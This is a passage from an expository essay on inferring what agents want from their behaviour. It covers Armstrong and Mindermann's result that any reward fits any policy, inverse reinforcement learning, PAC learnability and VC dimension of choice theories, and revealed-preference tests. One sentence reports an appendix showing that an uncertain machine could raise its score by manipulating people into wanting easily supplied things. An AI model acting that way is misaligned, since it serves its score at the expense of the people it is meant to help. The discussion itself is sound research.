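| Always-pear | Pear | Pear |

Four of the eight combinations lead the agent to take the apple. Only one of those four has the rational planner, even though taking the apple is what a rational apple-lover would do. The agent likes apples in two of the four and pears in the other two. If all eight combinations are equally likely, we learn nothing about which fruit it likes from seeing it take the apple.

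The numbers are far larger for the five-item chooser. Its planner assigns one of the 1,024 patterns of answers to each of the 120 possible rankings. Suppose the observer has all ten answers and they match the ranking A, B, C, D, E. For each of the 120 rankings, 1,024¹¹⁹ planners would produce those answers. The number of planner–ranking pairs that fit the answers therefore has 361 digits, and exactly one of those pairs includes the rational planner.

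The extra explanations involve incompetence rather than inconsistency. A chooser that likes E best but always takes the item it likes less still gives ten consistent answers, so it is rational by the exact definition. The count of pairs therefore supports the counting claim only if "irrational" includes serving one's wants badly.

### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the general problem of inferring a person's reward from their policy. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. A planner and a reward are compatible if the planner, given that reward, produces the policy.

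Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible reward belongs to some compatible pair. They call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems about the limits of all-purpose optimisation methods. The proof takes one line, because any reward can be paired with a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is, as the always-apple planner does. A perfectly rational planner fits this policy only if the reward makes the policy optimal, which a constant reward always does.

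Two other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, does not change which action is best. Many different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that an observer can resolve this by watching a rational agent in enough environments. This method fails when the planner is unknown, because any reward can be paired with a faulty planner that produces the same behaviour in every environment.

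A helper that doesn't know the right reward always risks a large loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved that, whatever policy the helper follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the helper has to fetch one fruit for the apple-taker. If it always fetches an apple, it fails every time when the person prefers pears. If it tosses a coin, it fails half the time whichever fruit the person prefers, and no other method guarantees a lower failure rate.

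### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face many explanations that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, as azsantosk did. They describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

- a fully rational planner, with the tailor-made reward that pays 1 for following the policy and 0 otherwise;
- a fully anti-rational planner, with the negative of that reward;
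- a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything.

Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long. Any compatible pair can generate the policy with a short instruction, say 100 bits, to feed the reward to the planner. No compatible pair can therefore be shorter than 999,900 bits, or the policy would have a program shorter than a million bits. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program would do, then take the action with the highest reward". If that instruction also takes 100 bits, the pair is at most 1,000,100 bits long. The intended pair, which describes what the person really wants and the mistakes they make, can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than any of the three degenerate pairs. These numbers are invented, but in any reasonable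 programming language the gap is similarly small compared with the policy.

Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged. If a woman seeks food, sleep and company and sometimes makes mistakes, her behaviour also fits a woman who seeks hunger, exhaustion and loneliness and is very bad at getting them. The second explanation needs only two extra instructions, one for each reversal, so preferring the simpler explanation hardly helps to distinguish a plausible reward from its opposite.

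Some obvious repairs don't work either. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't exclude the third degenerate pair, which takes no longer than the policy itself. It need not exclude the first pair either. To choose among 50 actions, a simple planner would run the policy 50 times to see which action earns the reward, but a planner that can read the reward's program could recognise this pattern and run the policy once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair already has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the first pair in half of all situations and the third in the rest.

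Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify people's errors precisely. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair must specify the size of this error for each product. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because in each one either every action is perfect or every action is a total failure. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so the policy alone may not determine which actions are errors.

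This is the weakest part of the case, and it is presented as a conjecture. The argument shows that the intended pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by specifying what the person wants and how they go wrong. The intended pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would be slightly longer. Even then, the intended pair would be shorter by only a few instructions, a difference that another programming language could cancel, and it would have almost no advantage over its mirror image.

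### When the difference matters

An observer who only wants to predict the person as they are now can ignore this ambiguity. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, so a physicist could use either to make predictions. Likewise, every compatible pair predicts the same actions, so picking the wrong one doesn't affect the predictions until the planner changes.

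If the apple-taker became perfectly rational, two of the four explanations predict that it would keep taking the apple, and the other two predict that it would switch to the pear. A commenter on the follow-up gave the more worrying example of someone who drinks coffee every day and has never tried heroin. Perhaps they would rather not drink coffee and do it only because of some limitation, or perhaps they would want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it. Both explanations can fit everything the person does, but a machine acting on the first would help them give up coffee, while one acting on the second would give them heroin.

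If an AI corrected its own biases, as azsantosk expected, its earlier behaviour would be a poor guide to its later behaviour unless the observer already knew which actions were mistakes. Greater ability can have the same effect. A mother who loses every chess game to her young son may be trying to win or trying to let him win. After a year of lessons, she will either beat him easily or lose on purpose more convincingly, and her earlier games don't show which.

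Planners can also change because someone interferes with them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann discuss manipulative advertisements. If people buy a product after seeing an advertisement, it may have made them want the product, or it may have overridden their judgement without changing what they want. The appendix shows that a machine unsure which is true could raise its own expected score by making people pursue something that is easy to supply.

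Even if an agent plans rationally and the observer knows what it wants, a change of circumstances can make its actions unpredictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, say tablets and injections. Of five equally common types of patient, two have healthy blood pressure. Tablets cure one of those two types, and injections cure both. Each treatment also cures one of the other three types. The AI has learned these cure rates, so it prefers injections, which cure three of the five types, to tablets, which cure two.

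Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. The AI might believe that injections will then cure four types out of five and tablets one, or that tablets will cure four and injections two. Both beliefs fit all the cure rates it has learned, so we can't tell from its past behaviour which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the AI could expect the cure rate for injections to be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than the rate for tablets to 80 points higher. If healthy blood pressure had been more common during training, the range could have been narrow enough to rule out one of the treatments.

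### Assumptions about how people err

People routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation or from a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what counts as acting well.

The most common assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip at random. This rules out the anti-rational planner and the planner that ignores rewards. It also leads observers to misread anyone who makes the same mistake repeatedly. An observer who expects only random slips will take a smoker's twenty cigarettes a day as strong evidence that she prefers smoking, even if she sincerely wants to quit.

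How rational people seem depends on what they are compared with, so it isn't enough to assume that they are nearly rational. *humans are stunningly rational and stunningly irrational* describes a scale from 0, for an agent that acts at random, to 1, for an agent that pursues human preferences with unlimited intelligence. An ordinary person might score 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ or less, because the agent at 1 could cure several diseases and become rich and admired. But someone who takes twenty steps to reach a door has done something that random movement would almost never achieve.

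An observer could instead learn how people err by watching them in tasks where the reward is known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. Someone who reliably takes $10 over $1 probably doesn't have an anti-rational planner. But in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out that researchers can't observe anyone's true reward directly. They have to infer it from what people say or do, which already requires a view about human error. The $10 test also assumes that people want more money, which seems safe because almost everyone agrees with it. The observer must also assume that the person plans the same way when choosing fruit.

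Donald Davidson, who co-wrote the 1955 paper on rational preference rankings, later considered a similar problem in language: how to interpret a speaker when one knows neither what the speaker believes nor what the words mean. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. Applied to the apple-taker, the principle rules out the pear-lover who always gets it wrong and counts against the pear-lover who takes apples regardless. The agent likes apples in both remaining explanations, so charity settles what it likes, but not whether it would switch if it came to prefer pears.

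An interpreter who is too charitable ends up with the first degenerate pair, in which everything a person does is intentional. Another example in the comments on the follow-up is a drunk man who knocks over his friend's dresser. A fully charitable interpreter would say he planned to. To avoid this, interpreters need some idea of what people are likely to want, which they usually base on what they themselves want.

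*preferences as an instinctive stance* argues that other people's preferences seem obvious because evolution has given people a way of understanding others that draws on how they understand themselves. People therefore attribute wants to each other easily, and those attributions predict behaviour well. An observer who didn't share this way of understanding might find it simpler to treat everyone as fully rational, and no amount of data would prove that observer wrong. Charity is therefore more persuasive when people interpret each other than when an AI interprets people or people interpret an AI.

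An observer could also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker but is playing against a very confident Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may want to lose so that he feels flattered. She calls, matching his bet. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose. The procedures differ although the action is the same. But the observer has to know which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

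### How much a known planner reveals

Once the observer fixes the planner, the reward becomes much less ambiguous. Researchers often assume a maximum-entropy planner, which values reward but also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. For such a planner, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that would produce a given policy:

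reward for an action = ln(probability of the action) + v(current state) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards, and v can assign any number to each state, provided it is zero once the task ends. If there is only one decision and the agent takes the apple 80% of the time, the apple's reward is ln 0.8 + v and the pear's is ln 0.2 + v. The observer can't find v, but it adds the same amount to both rewards, so the apple is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more than the pear.

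Longer tasks leave more room for ambiguity. Suppose a walker gets five extra points for entering a park and loses five for leaving it. Without discounting, every walk through the park has the same total as before, so the walker's behaviour doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that adjustments of this kind are essentially the only ambiguity left. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour can't reveal rewards for situations the agent never reaches.

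This ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. An inferred reward might give the walker extra points for turning left because that used to lead to the park, but in another town a left turn may lead to a motorway. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two conditions that help. If the observer knows of some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, the observer can work out the reward exactly. If the observer has watched the agent in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, the inferred reward will carry over to new environments even if some ambiguity remains.

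All of this depends on assuming the right planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of the agent's decisions still produces a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's own. For example, an agent that prefers pears but has an anti-rational planner might take the apple 80% of the time. The formula would still assign the apple a reward 1.39 higher than the pear's.

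*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of three standard planners, one perfectly optimal and two noisily rational in different ways. It also gives exact conditions for how far a real agent can depart from each planner before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human planning will ever be entirely accurate, so it matters whether a small error about the planner causes a small or a large error about the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes inferences based on such models as potentially very brittle.

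### When errors reveal more than perfect choices

Chan and colleagues found that an irrational agent can reveal more about its reward than a rational one if the observer knows exactly how the agent is irrational. They simulated people with eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise, in small artificial worlds with 64 possible rewards. An observer who knew the type and degree of each person's error inferred the reward from their behaviour. After 30 steps, the observer had learned more from seven of the eight kinds of error than from perfect rationality. This comparison used the most informative degree of each error, and at many other degrees the observer learned less than from a rational person.

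The same effect appeared with a simulated driver merging into traffic. The driver had one of four rewards, which differed in how much weight they gave to keeping to a target speed. An observer trying to infer the reward would score 1.39 with no information, on a scale where lower is better. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead improved the score only to 1.38, because that driver behaved in much the same way whatever the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward gave enough weight to speed, and watching this driver improved the score to 0.69.

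The observer has to assume the right type of error, however. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed random noise but the person made systematic errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. An observer that expects only random slips concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. An observer that knew the type of error but not its exact degree often did better than one that assumed noise. The people were all simulated, so the experiments don't show how well an observer could identify the errors of real people.

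An agent's mistakes can reveal how strongly it prefers one option to another. Suppose the pear is worth 0 and the apple is worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational agent takes the apple every time in all three cases, so an observer can't tell from its choices how much it likes apples. A noisily rational agent with β = 1 takes the apple 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the cases apart.

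Chan and colleagues prove that this information can be essential when circumstances change. Suppose the agent must choose between a pear and a gamble with a 40% chance of an apple and a 60% chance of a bitter fruit worth −1. The gamble is worth −0.2 on average if the apple is worth 1, and +0.2 if the apple is worth 2. An observer who has watched the rational agent take a thousand apples can't tell whether it will gamble. But if the observer has watched the noisy agent take the apple 88% of the time, they know that the gamble is the better option for it, and that it would gamble if something corrected its errors. With its errors uncorrected, it will gamble only 55% of the time.

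## How much easier a consistent agent is to learn and predict

The strongest case for azsantosk's forecasting claim is that transitivity lets an observer infer many choices from a few. Suppose the five-item chooser takes A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. An observer who knows that the chooser is transitive can infer the other six choices from these four, but one who knows nothing else about the chooser can infer none of them. The advantage grows with the number of items. Thirty items make 435 pairs, and 29 answers can be enough to settle them all.

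Salant (2007), in *On the learnability of majority rule*, credits the economist Ariel Rubinstein with proving that N−1 examples are enough to convey any ranking of N items, and that fewer are never enough. But the examples must compare neighbours in the ranking, so whoever picks them has to know the ranking already. Five items form ten pairs, and an observer who sees four of those pairs at random has a 1 in 210 chance of seeing the right four. An observer who doesn't know the ranking but can choose each question after hearing the last answer may need seven questions, because six answers can distinguish only 64 of the 120 possible rankings.

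### Learning from random examples

Most forecasters can't choose which examples they see. Computer scientists study this situation as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The observer knows which family the agent's rule belongs to, such as the family of all rankings, and sees the agent's answers to some random questions. The observer then picks any rule in the family that fits those answers and uses it to predict the answers to new questions from the same source.

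"Approximately correct" means the rule gets at most a small share ε of the new answers wrong. "Probably" means the observer finds such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. The observer can fail because an unlucky sample might consist of one question repeated. A family of rules is learnable if, for any ε and δ, some finite number of examples is enough, whichever rule the agent follows and however often each question comes up.

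Suppose a listener has a fixed ranking of 1,000 songs, and a streaming company sees which song the listener picks from random pairs. The company wants to be 95% sure of finding a ranking that predicts at least 90% of future choices. Any ranking that falls short of 90% has less than a 0.9 chance of fitting each example, so its chance of fitting n examples is below 0.9ⁿ. There are 1,000! possible rankings, so the chance that any bad ranking fits all n examples is below 1,000! × 0.9ⁿ. This bound falls below 5% at about 56,000 examples, far fewer than the 499,500 possible pairs of songs.

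Suppose instead that the listener decides each pair by a separate coin toss and sticks to the result. The company then can't use the pairs it has seen to predict the others. To get 90% of its predictions right, it must see 80% of the pairs and guess the rest, half of which it will get right on average. Because random examples repeat, this takes about 800,000 examples, at least fourteen times as many as for the listener with a ranking.

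The calculation for the ranking uses only the number of rules in the family and doesn't depend on their being transitive. If the observer doesn't know the prices, someone who always buys the second-cheapest wine also follows one of at most N! rules, one for each order of prices, so the same bound applies. A single purpose helps the observer by making the family small, and other kinds of regularity can do the same.

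### The VC dimension

Counting the rules in a family doesn't work when the family is infinite, and it often overestimates how many examples it takes to learn a rule from a finite one. A better measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of questions for which every combination of answers fits some rule in the family.

For rankings of five items, A to E, the VC dimension is 4. There are 16 ways to answer the four pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, and each fits at least one ranking. Any five pairs contain a loop, such as AB, BC and AC, and no ranking fits answers that go round the loop, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. By the same reasoning, the VC dimension for N items is N−1. For a chooser who can answer every pair in any way, the VC dimension is the number of pairs, which is 10 for five items and 499,500 for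 a thousand.

Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, give the number of examples that the best method needs when questions come up in the most awkward proportions. For a family with VC dimension d, it is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Doubling the VC dimension therefore roughly doubles the number of examples needed, and halving the error rate exactly doubles it. Much higher confidence requires few extra examples, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

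In *Learnability and rationality of choice* (2003), Gil Kalai extends the comparison to menus of every size. He proves that an observer can learn a choice function with a rationalising ordering from a number of examples proportional to N, the number of items. Learning an arbitrary choice function takes far more examples, because the choice from one menu gives no information about the choice from any other. With thirty items, there are more than a billion menus, and the observer would have to see the choices from most of them.

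Kalai also proves that no family of choice rules that treats all the alternatives alike can be PAC-learned from a number of examples that grows more slowly than the number needed for rankings. A family treats the alternatives alike if renaming the items turns each of its rules into a rule that is also in the family. The result would be false without this condition, because the family containing only "take the item nearest the front of the alphabet" needs no examples. But an observer who assumes that family already knows what the chooser likes, and Kalai's result applies to observers who have no idea which items the chooser likes.

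Other assumptions can also make behaviour easy to learn. In *Learnability and Rationality of Choice*, an earlier version of the article, Kalai (2001) counts a family as learnable if the number of examples needed to learn it grows no faster than a fixed power of N. By that standard, several other natural families are learnable, including some that describe the joint choices of several agents acting strategically.

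### Consistent agents that are hard to learn

Transitivity helps only when the same items come up repeatedly. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) explain why with a story about Alice, a theorist, and Bob, a journal editor. Alice wants evidence for her theory of how people choose. She can't tamper with people's answers, but she can choose the questions, and she may pick ones where any answers would fit her theory. To rule this out, Bob must insist on more questions than the theory's VC dimension.

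If Alice assumes only that people have complete and transitive preferences, and there are infinitely many things to ask about, no number of questions is enough to learn to predict their choices. She can ask people to choose between tea and coffee, then trains and buses, then cats and dogs, without ever using an item twice. Any answers fit some ranking, so a consistent person who prefers tea to coffee and trains to buses may prefer either cats or dogs. The VC dimension is therefore infinite. A family of preferences is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, so transitivity alone doesn't make people's choices learnable here.

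To make predictions across different items, the observer needs to know how the agent's preferences between them are related. Basu and Echenique compare three theories of this relationship for choices under uncertainty. Suppose a farmer choosing a crop knows what each one would earn in a wet, mild or dry summer, but not which kind of summer is coming. The farmer cares only about earnings and values each extra pound equally.

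- Under expected utility, the farmer assigns a probability to each kind of summer and picks the crop with the highest average earnings.
- Under max–min expected utility, the farmer has several sets of probabilities in mind and judges each crop by whichever set makes its average earnings lowest.
- Under Choquet expected utility, the farmer gives a weight to every event, but the weights need not add up. For example, "wet or mild" can have more weight than "wet" and "mild" have between them.

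Economists developed the two looser theories because many people prefer to bet on events with known odds. No single set of probabilities can account for that pattern, as Daniel Ellsberg showed in a thought experiment. But the looser theories are much harder to learn:

| Theory | VC dimension with 10 possible states | With 20 possible states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
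| Max–min | infinite | infinite |

The VC dimension of expected utility equals the number of states, while that of the Choquet theory grows exponentially with the number of states. For max–min, the VC dimension is 2 when there are two states, but infinite when there are three or more. Basu and Echenique say that it would become finite if the observer could limit how complicated the farmer's collection of probabilities is.

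All three farmers can compare any two crops and have transitive preferences, so each has a single purpose in the exact sense. They differ in how much one choice reveals about the next. The expected-utility farmer applies the same few probabilities to every crop, so each choice helps to narrow down what those probabilities are. The max–min farmer's collection of probabilities can have any number of corners, so there can always be another corner that matters only for crops the observer hasn't asked about.

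The same problem arises with shopping. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2018) distinguishes explaining a shopper's past purchases from predicting future ones. It cites a proof by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that if the observer assumes only that the shopper maximises some utility function and likes having more of everything, no finite number of purchases can guarantee useful predictions. A method that builds a utility function to fit the purchases will usually produce one whose description is about as long as the list of purchases, much like the tailor-made utility functions that fit any behaviour.

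Prediction becomes possible if each extra unit of a good always adds the same amount of utility. If a shopper buys all the apples on offer at £2 each and leaves the pears at £1, an apple must be worth at least twice as much to her as a pear. Each purchase limits the relative values of the goods in this way. Zadimoghaddam and Roth prove that the number of purchases needed for prediction grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of goods.

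Chase and Prasad find an even larger gain for choices over time. In their model, an agent chooses between plans that pay different amounts in each of T periods, and gives later payments less weight. If the weights can decline in any pattern, the VC dimension is between T−1 and T+1. If the weights follow a standard formula with one or two unknown numbers, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of T. This holds for exponential discounting, which is consistent over time, and for hyperbolic discounting, which isn't. The theorem covers choices made on a single date, so it doesn't show that an observer could predict a hyperbolic discounter's reversals without knowing how the weights shift.

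An observer who can choose the questions learns even faster. Suppose the observer wants to find the smallest payment tomorrow that someone would prefer to $10 today, and knows it is between $10 and $20. Asking about $15 halves the range, and ten questions chosen this way narrow it to about one cent. It would take roughly a thousand random questions to get that close.

### Predicting a committee

A group can be almost as easy to learn as an individual even when it has no single purpose. Salant studies committees whose members each rank the options and choose between pairs of them by majority vote. With three members, the committee's choices can form a cycle, so an observer who sees it choose A over B and B over C can't be sure it would choose A over C.

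To predict such a committee with certainty, an observer may have to see every choice it makes. Suppose a committee's choices agree with the ranking A, B, C, D, E on nine of the ten pairs, and only A against E remains. A committee with a single ranking would have to choose A. But suppose the three members have these rankings:

- A, B, C, D, E
- E, A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, E, A

Two of the three members prefer E to A, but the majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C, D, E on every other pair. The first nine choices therefore don't determine the tenth.

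An inconsistent agent's choices about a new option are also harder to predict. If a person has ranked a thousand songs, an observer who learns which two a new song falls between can predict every choice between it and the others. A three-member committee may have no consistent ranking, so the observer may need to see it compare the new song with all thousand.

The difference nearly disappears if the observer can tolerate some errors. Salant proves that the number of random examples needed to predict most of a three-member committee's choices is proportional to N, just as it is for a single ranking. The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of why. Three rankings of a thousand songs can be combined in (1,000!)³ ways, which triples the bound from about 56,000 examples to about 168,000, still far fewer than the 800,000 needed for a listener whose choices have no pattern.

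Larger committees are harder to learn, because the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of members. A large enough committee can produce any pattern of choices. Kalai conjectured in 2001 that the choices of a large society are never learnable if they genuinely combine the choices of its members. Salant identifies an exception, a society where every decision wins by a clear margin. If at least 60% of members support each decision, for instance, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of members.

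Salant adds that the results apply to one person who compares options on several criteria and takes whichever wins on most of them. Someone who chooses flats by price, size and location can therefore have cyclic preferences and still be about as easy to predict, most of the time, as someone with a single ranking. If the observer can also find out how the flats rank on each criterion, 3(N−1) examples are enough to predict every choice.

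### How often random choices look consistent

The theorems assume that the agent is consistent. In practice, an observer usually has to infer consistency from a limited record, which may fit a single purpose by chance. If the five-item chooser answers at random, it will always pass a test of the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, but by the earlier count of transitive patterns it has only an 11.7% chance of passing a test of all ten pairs.

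Economists apply a similar test to shopping. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the second was cheaper, she reveals a strict preference for the first. Her purchases fit a utility function as long as no cycle of these preferences includes a strict one.

In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) measured how demanding such a test is by simulating shoppers who spend their whole budget at random. The test's power is the share of these shoppers who fail it.

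As an example of low power, suppose a shopper has £12 each week to spend on apples and pears. Apples cost £1 and pears £2 in the first week, and the prices are swapped in the second. She fails the test only if she buys more than four pears in the first week and more than four apples in the second. She would fail, for example, by buying two apples and five pears, then five apples and two pears. Each basket cost £12 when she bought it but would have cost £9 in the other week, so each week she passed over the other basket even though it was cheaper.

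If she chooses at random along her budget line, the chance of buying that many pears in the first week is one in three, and so is the chance of buying that many apples in the second. She therefore fails one time in nine, or 11% of the time. If shoppers who waste less than 10% of their budget also pass, only 7% of random shoppers fail. If her budget rises to £30 in the second week, she can't fail, because she couldn't have afforded any of her second-week baskets in the first week. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) describes this as a weakness of tests that use annual data, since incomes tend to grow while relative prices change little.

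A reported 57% of subjects failed a test of consistency in an experiment by Reinhard Sippel with ten budgets and eight goods, compared with 30% in an experiment with five budgets and six kinds of orange juice. The second group was not necessarily more consistent, because its members had fewer chances to contradict themselves.

In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) correct for how easy a test is to pass. They use a measure by the economist Reinhard Selten, which is the share of people who pass minus the share of all possible behaviour that would pass. In the test with apples and pears, 89% of all possible behaviour would pass, so if 95% of real shoppers passed, their score would be only 6 percentage points. Beatty and Crawford conclude from panel data that this correction can radically change one's view of how well the theory performs.

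Comparing real shoppers with simulated ones who spend at random is a weak test of the theory, because real people have habits. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also simulate shoppers by drawing from the choices that people actually made. In one experiment, those choices were concentrated near the points where the budget lines crossed. In the apples and pears example, someone who buys four of each every week always passes the test, whether she is maximising utility or buying out of habit. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly until the data show that she approximately maximises utility.

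In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) connect the power of these tests to PAC learning. They assume a known limit on how fast a shopper's purchases can change as prices and income change. Any purchasing rule that obeys this limit and fits enough random purchases must be close to her true rule everywhere. If her true rule is far from rational, no rational rule within the limit can fit all those purchases, so she will eventually fail the test. They warn that ten purchases may be too few, and that the limit may be hard to determine for a real shopper.

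Their result also shows that an observer can learn to predict a shopper whose purchases change gradually with prices, even if those purchases fit no utility function. Beigman and Vohra show that a shopper who does maximise a utility function can still be impossible to learn. So in shopping, consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for an observer to learn what someone will buy.

### How much a theory rules out

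Selten's measure counts only exact fits, so it works poorly for theories that make numerical predictions. Almost no random set of numbers will match such a theory exactly, even if the theory can come very close to all of them. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) therefore measures how closely a theory can fit random data.

In one experiment, people said what sure amount of money they considered as good as each of 25 lotteries. To measure how restrictive a theory of these choices is, researchers also generate 100 artificial sets of answers. The answers are random, except that each amount must lie between the lottery's two prizes, and if one lottery is clearly better than another, its amount must be at least as high. The researchers fit the theory to each artificial set as closely as they can, then divide its error by the error from predicting each lottery's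 average payout. The average of these ratios is the theory's restrictiveness. A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that never improves on the average payout scores 1.

They combine this with completeness, which measures how well the theory predicts the real answers. Predicting the average payout gave an error of 98.32, the best possible predictions gave 61.87, and cumulative prospect theory gave 63.75. Prospect theory therefore achieved 95% of the possible improvement over predicting the average payout ((98.32 − 63.75) ÷ (98.32 − 61.87)).

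In prospect theory, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people can treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Fudenberg and colleagues' version has three adjustable numbers. One determines how quickly the value of each extra dollar declines, and the other two determine how people weight probabilities. With some settings, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 9%. Setting the two weighting numbers so that people take probabilities at face value turns the theory into expected utility.

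| What the theory can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Weighting of probabilities only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value of money and one weighting number | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| All three (prospect theory) | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Prospect theory fits the real answers almost perfectly, but its errors on random answers are also less than a third of those from predicting the average payout. Much of its success therefore comes from its flexibility. Expected utility rules out far more possible answers, but it predicts the real ones badly.

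Anyone who follows prospect theory gives every lottery a value, so they have a complete and transitive ranking and a single purpose in the exact sense. This consistency rules out few ways of valuing simple lotteries. The stricter standard of von Neumann and Morgenstern rules out many, at least in the form tested here, but it would mislead an observer who applied it to these people. A theory helps predict behaviour only if people don't do what it rules out.

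The formula is also only part of what a forecaster knows. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) finds that the formulas of expected utility and prospect theory exclude little conceivable behaviour, but that the range of settings found in earlier studies excludes most of what is left. Predictions that use settings drawn from that range, without fitting them to the new data, keep 66% of the completeness of fitted prospect theory and 85% of the completeness of fitted expected utility. Much of a forecaster's advantage therefore comes from knowing roughly how other people value money and risk, not just from knowing that this person's choices are consistent.

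### What the learning theorems assume

PAC guarantees apply only to new questions from the same source as the examples. If the streaming company has seen the listener choose only between jazz songs, it has no guarantee about rock. The guarantee also limits only how often predictions are wrong, regardless of how serious the errors are. If one in a thousand of a nurse's decisions concerns an emergency, a rule that correctly predicts 99% of the nurse's decisions could still be wrong about every emergency.

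The agent must also keep the same purpose throughout. If the listener's tastes change after 30,000 examples, the old choices may conflict with the new ones, so no ranking fits them all, or the old choices may fit a ranking the listener no longer has. The guarantee also fails if the agent changes its behaviour in response to the observer's forecasts, as players who learn about each other do.

Assuming that an agent is consistent can lead to confident mistakes if it isn't consistent at all. Suppose an agent chooses by flipping a coin, and happens to take A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. An observer who assumes it is consistent will feel certain how it would choose in the other six pairs, and will be wrong about three of them on average.

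Finally, the observer needs to know which options count as the same. If the options are described so finely that none appears twice, every set of questions is like Alice's questions about tea, trains and cats, and the observer can predict nothing from the agent's past choices, even knowing that the agent is perfectly consistent.

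## Rational agents that are hard to predict

The learning theorems apply to an observer who has already seen the agent make many choices of the kind being predicted. Knowing that an agent is rational helps an observer less if the observer has not seen its past choices, has seen only choices made under other conditions, is less capable than the agent, or is playing against it.

### When the observer doesn't know the purpose

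Suppose a visitor arrives at a bus station where ten buses leave for ten different sights, such as a castle, a zoo and a lighthouse. The visitor wants to see one of them, and the observer thinks all ten are equally likely. The usual measure of the observer's uncertainty about which bus the visitor will take is Shannon entropy:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability the observer assigns to action a, and the sum runs over all possible actions. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If ten buses are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

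If U is the visitor's purpose, this uncertainty splits into two parts:

H(A) = H(A|U) + I(A;U)

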